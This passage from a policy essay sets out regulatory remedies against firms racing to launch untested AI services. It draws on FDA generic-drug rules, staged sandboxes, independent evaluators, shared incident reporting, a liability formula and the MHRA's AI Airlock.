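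The FDA refuses to review generic drug applications that are incomplete. Its *ANDA Submissions* (2016) lists the grounds for refusal and calls it wasteful for companies to submit incomplete applications and "repair" them over several rounds. The FDA turned away 10 to 14 percent of generic applications in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. In 2015 the most common reason was inadequate stability data, which show whether a drug keeps its quality over time. Stability tests take months, so a company in a hurry could easily apply without enough data.

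By 2025 the FDA was refusing to receive only 3 percent of generic drug applications, as Eglovitch reports in *OGD director touts drop in refuse-to-receive determinations* (2026). Clear standards may have helped, but the rate was still 12.2 percent in 2018, more than a year after the FDA issued the 2016 version of its standards. It then fell to 5.7 percent in one year, so something else probably contributed.

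For an AI service, the requirement could state the highest acceptable harm rate, the confidence level and the rules for counting cases. With a 2 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, a firm needs 149 cases with no harm, or 236 cases with at most one. The firm should have to choose its sample size before it starts. If it could plan 149 cases and extend the test to 236 after finding one harm, a service with a harm rate of exactly 2 percent would have a 7.5 percent chance of passing, compared with about 5 percent if the sample size is fixed.

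The main drawback is that the regulator may choose badly. A generic drug copies one the FDA already understands, but the first AI service of its kind is new to everyone. A sensible compromise is for the regulator to set the harm limit and the counting rules early, and let the first applicant propose how to test for harm. The regulator would still have to check that the proposed test can detect the harms that matter.

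### Approving applicants together

A regulator can also accept applications until a set date and let every successful applicant launch on the same day. This weakens the first premise, that being first is profitable, because firms that launch together have no lead to rush for. A shared launch day also helps when applications are secret, because a firm needn't fear that a hidden rival will launch before it does.

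The FDA's one-day window works because the law often sets the day. AI firms become ready at different times, so they need a longer window. South Korea gives a nine-month reward for challenging a drug patent, and a company that files within 14 days of the first challenger can still win it by getting the first favorable decision, according to *Moderating the impact of patent linkage on access to medicines*. The FCA's early cohorts had windows of about two months, but the FCA used them to admit firms to tests, not to coordinate their launches.

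Batching approvals makes the best-prepared firm wait. With two approval dates a year, a firm that finishes at a random moment waits three months on average. A deadline can also cause a rush, since a firm that misses it loses half a year. The regulator can reduce that pressure by rejecting incomplete applications, so that a firm filing early with too few cases also loses its place in the batch.

A regulator should avoid promising a decision by a fixed date, because FDA deadlines have been linked to unsafe drugs, though that link is disputed. A safer rule sets the earliest date on which any firm may launch and lets difficult reviews run past it.

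### Counting stages in cases

In staged authorization, the terms of each stage can make firms hurry. If a waiver lasts 12 months, a firm that spends three of them testing has nine left to earn money. Measuring progress by the number of cases rather than by time removes this penalty, which weakens the second premise, that the reward makes firms hurry. Utah's stages and California's test miles already work this way, though Utah's waivers still expire after a set time.

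The period can also start later. The 180 days of exclusivity for a generic drug start when the first company begins selling it, not when the FDA approves it. Utah made a similar change for Nolla.

A popular service could still finish a stage before slow harms appear. One answer is to count a case only after a follow-up period. If that period is 90 days, a firm that takes one week to collect its cases finishes the stage after about 97 days, and a firm that takes four weeks finishes after about 118. The faster firm still finishes three weeks earlier, but it can't shorten the follow-up by signing up more patients or giving reviewers less time.

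This delays the savings that make AI services cheap, because professionals keep checking every case in the meantime. A service with few customers may also be unable to meet the requirement. A specialist service that handles two cases a week would need almost two and a half years to reach 250, so the regulator might let it stay under full review indefinitely or accept good evidence from another state.

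### Independent testers and shared incident data

A firm that tests its own service can choose easy cases or friendly reviewers. If the regulator assigns an outside evaluator who picks the cases, a firm in a hurry can't weaken the evidence that way, and the regulator is less likely to accept weak results by mistake. Utah has begun to move toward this approach.

Evaluation costs money and can create a queue. If the firm chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient to get more work. The firm could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would then assign the evaluator. This avoids most of that problem, but a small startup may struggle to pay the fee. The regulator could lend the startup the money and collect it from the startup's later revenue.

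If every firm must report injuries and near misses after launch to a shared database, a regulator can see when three services built on the same model make the same mistake and demand better evidence from the fourth applicant. This makes the fourth premise less likely to hold. Self-driving companies already report crashes to the US government, but Tesla withheld descriptions and Cruise filed incomplete reports, which shows that the data's usefulness depends heavily on what companies must include.

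Publishing incident reports also lets rivals learn about a service's worst faults without compensating the firm that found them. This gives firms less reason to go first and more reason to hide their mistakes. Patients shouldn't have to wait for a warning, so it makes sense to require immediate reports and compensate first movers in another way.

### Paying pioneers for evidence that rivals use

US drug law already rewards companies for producing evidence. For five years after the FDA approves a new drug, a follower can't use the original company's data to win approval, according to *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World*, so it must run its own trials or wait. The law gives three years of protection for data that support a new use or dose, and six extra months for data on children.

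These rewards suit the problem better than a prize for filing first, because a company has to produce the evidence to earn them. They also keep cheaper copies off the market, which is a serious drawback for patients. Five years would be far too long for AI software that firms replace every few months.

A fee could have the same effect without keeping anyone out. In the earlier example of the AI tax adviser, going first left the startup $2 million worse off when its rival could follow quickly. If the rival paid the startup $1 million to use its test cases, the two would end up even. A much larger fee would make going first attractive again and could restart the race.

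The regulator would need to keep the test cases private and run them herself, since a rival that has seen them can tune its software to pass. She should also pay only for good cases, because otherwise a pioneer could collect fees for a test that mainly favors its own product.

### When one state accepts another's approval

Accepting another state's approval avoids repeated testing, but it also makes the first approval more valuable. If the ten states in the earlier example accepted one another's decisions, their fifty first approvals in medicine would fall to five, but each would give a firm access to all ten states. Firms would then have more reason to hurry and to look for the state with the weakest requirements.

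A common minimum evidence requirement deals with the second problem. States would accept one another's approvals only if the firm had met that requirement, so a lenient state could still let a service operate within its own borders, but its approval alone wouldn't let the service operate in other states. This weakens the fourth premise in the situation where it is most likely to hold, which is sandbox arbitrage. Germany's split between national approval of a driverless vehicle and local approval of its routes is a useful model.

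Agreement among states takes time, and the most reluctant state may push the minimum too high or the most eager one too low. A mistaken approval would also reach ten states at once. For the first year, the other states might do better to accept the test results but limit the number of customers.

### How much a firm should pay for harm

Liability works on the second premise by making an early release more expensive if it goes wrong. Choi and colleagues derive the amount that would give a firm without rivals the same reasons as society to release or wait:

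L = D/(1+C)

L is what the firm pays if its service is unsafe, D is the total harm, and C is what customers gain from a safe service beyond the price they pay. All three are expressed as multiples of the firm's profit from a safe service. Under the formula, the firm pays the same share of the harm from an unsafe service as it keeps of the benefit from a safe one.

Suppose a safe service earns the firm $10 million and gives customers another $10 million in benefits, while an unsafe one does $100 million of harm. Then C is 1 and D is 10, so L is 5, or $50 million. The firm gets half the benefit and pays for half the harm. A public fund could pay the victims the other $50 million. If the firm had to pay the full $100 million, it would hold back some services worth releasing, because it would bear all the losses and get only half the gains.

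The earlier race example used a liability of 5. At that level, the two firms would earn more in total by testing first, and with these values for C and D, society would also be better off. Yet both released untested when the first mover kept 80 percent of the market. The formula aligns the firms' combined interest with society's, but each firm also wants to take customers from the other. A firm that gains $3 million this way at its rival's expense adds nothing to their combined earnings.

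A court could make the firms pay more, and in the example about $62 million would be enough to stop the race. But the court would need to know how large a lead the first mover could expect, and the higher payment would make a firm without rivals too cautious. It would also do little to deter a startup that can't pay, as the Cerebral case showed.

Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first mover's lead as well, for instance through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Rivals could then catch up more cheaply. But if most firms adapted the same open model, shared flaws could make a race more likely. For a licensed service, it may be simpler to require the provider to let customers take their records to a rival.

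### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how liability works alongside the powers to approve a product before launch and withdraw it later. The model has one firm and tracks the estimated chance that its product is good. The firm pays for tests until the estimate falls low enough that it gives up (say, 30 percent) or rises high enough that it launches (say, 80 percent). Customers' use then provides more evidence, and the product comes off the market if the estimate falls too far.

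Without regulation, the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches immediately and never withdraws the product. A liability rule can make it withdraw at the right moment, by the same proportional logic as the formula above. But the firm pays the whole cost of testing and keeps only part of the benefit, so it abandons some promising products too early and launches others on too little evidence. When tests are expensive, even a firm with no rival can test too little under a liability rule that seems fair.

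The best combination of liability and standards for approval and withdrawal depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that share is small, Henry and colleagues would set both standards at the levels best for society and use liability to stop the firm from repeatedly testing a poor product in the hope of lucky results. If the share is large, they would remove liability and loosen both standards, because otherwise the firm wouldn't pay for enough testing to find out whether a useful product works.

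At $4 a renewal, most of the benefit of AI prescribing may go to patients, so easy approval without liability could be the best policy under the model. Applying that policy to a pioneer would be risky, because the model has no rival and so leaves out the danger that a racing firm will stop testing as soon as it meets a loose standard. Loose approval also relies on learning from use, which failed for stents in Europe because nobody kept systematic records.

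Henry and colleagues use aircraft certification as their example of lenient approval backed by liability. They cite an audit that found one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX won certification 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed. The prospect of large payouts to passengers' families evidently wasn't enough to prevent the second crash. A regulator who wants to approve AI services early should first make sure she will hear about harm and can stop a service quickly.

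### A sandbox with no approval to win

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, addresses the first premise in the simplest way, by running a sandbox that does not approve products. The sandbox, called the AI Airlock, opened in 2024 and is for AI software that counts as a medical device. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls it "not a route to market". Companies work with the regulator on a specific problem, such as how to test software when real data are scarce, but they still need ordinary clearance to sell their products.

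Companies applied even though taking part did not give them permission to sell, so they evidently valued the regulator's advice. According to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), the pilot accepted 4 of 36 applications and the next phase accepted 7 of 51.

The MHRA published the pilot's lessons for everyone. AutoMedica found that its system made fewer errors when it drew on verified clinical sources than when it relied on a general-purpose model alone. Philips used a language model to write artificial radiology reports for testing, but found limitations when it used another to judge their quality. Work with Newton's Tree showed how continuous monitoring could detect clinicians who rely too heavily on AI because they are tired or short of time. Such monitoring would help regulators who count a doctor's approval as evidence of safety.

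But the Airlock can't show how often a service harms patients in ordinary use. Datasphere lists supervised real-world deployment among the Airlock's methods, but testing a handful of products for about six months would reveal few rare harms. The sandbox also doesn't get services to patients any sooner. Companies earn no revenue from it to pay for larger trials, and they still race for ordinary clearance outside it.

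The pilot was also rushed, even though companies gained nothing by being first. The MHRA says that it ran on "compressed timelines", which Datasphere blames on the government's yearly budget cycle. A regulator that hurries its own program can end up with less evidence, even when companies aren't racing each other.

### What the remedies cost in delay and free-riding

Most of these remedies cause delay, and delay can also hurt people. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets gets no benefit from a careful application that arrives next year. Delay can still be worthwhile, as Grennan and Town found for stents. A published requirement may also save time, as Stern found for heart devices.

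Free-riding is harder to fix because several remedies make going first less attractive. In the earlier example, a firm that went first alone expected to lose 0.05 even though it kept 60 percent of the later market, while it would earn 0.056 if both firms waited. If a regulator made the firms split the later market evenly, the expected loss would rise to 0.125. Easier switching would then make both firms even less willing to go first.

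A payment for evidence can offset this. In the same example, a pioneer that keeps 60 percent of the market would need about 0.11 times the whole market's earnings in one period to make going first worthwhile, and one that keeps half would need about 0.18 times. If the market earns $20 million in a period, those payments are about $2.1 million and $3.6 million. A state might reasonably pay that for a good public record of how a new service performs, but it shouldn't pay a firm that would have applied anyway.

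A regulator can partly tell which problem she has from the number of applicants. If several firms file early with the minimum number of cases, reviewing them as a batch and requiring more cases is more useful than a subsidy. If nobody applies, as in many American fintech sandboxes, delaying the first firm until others arrive could leave the state with no service. The regulator should ask firms why they stayed away before she pays them, because they may have thought the state's waiver was worth too little.
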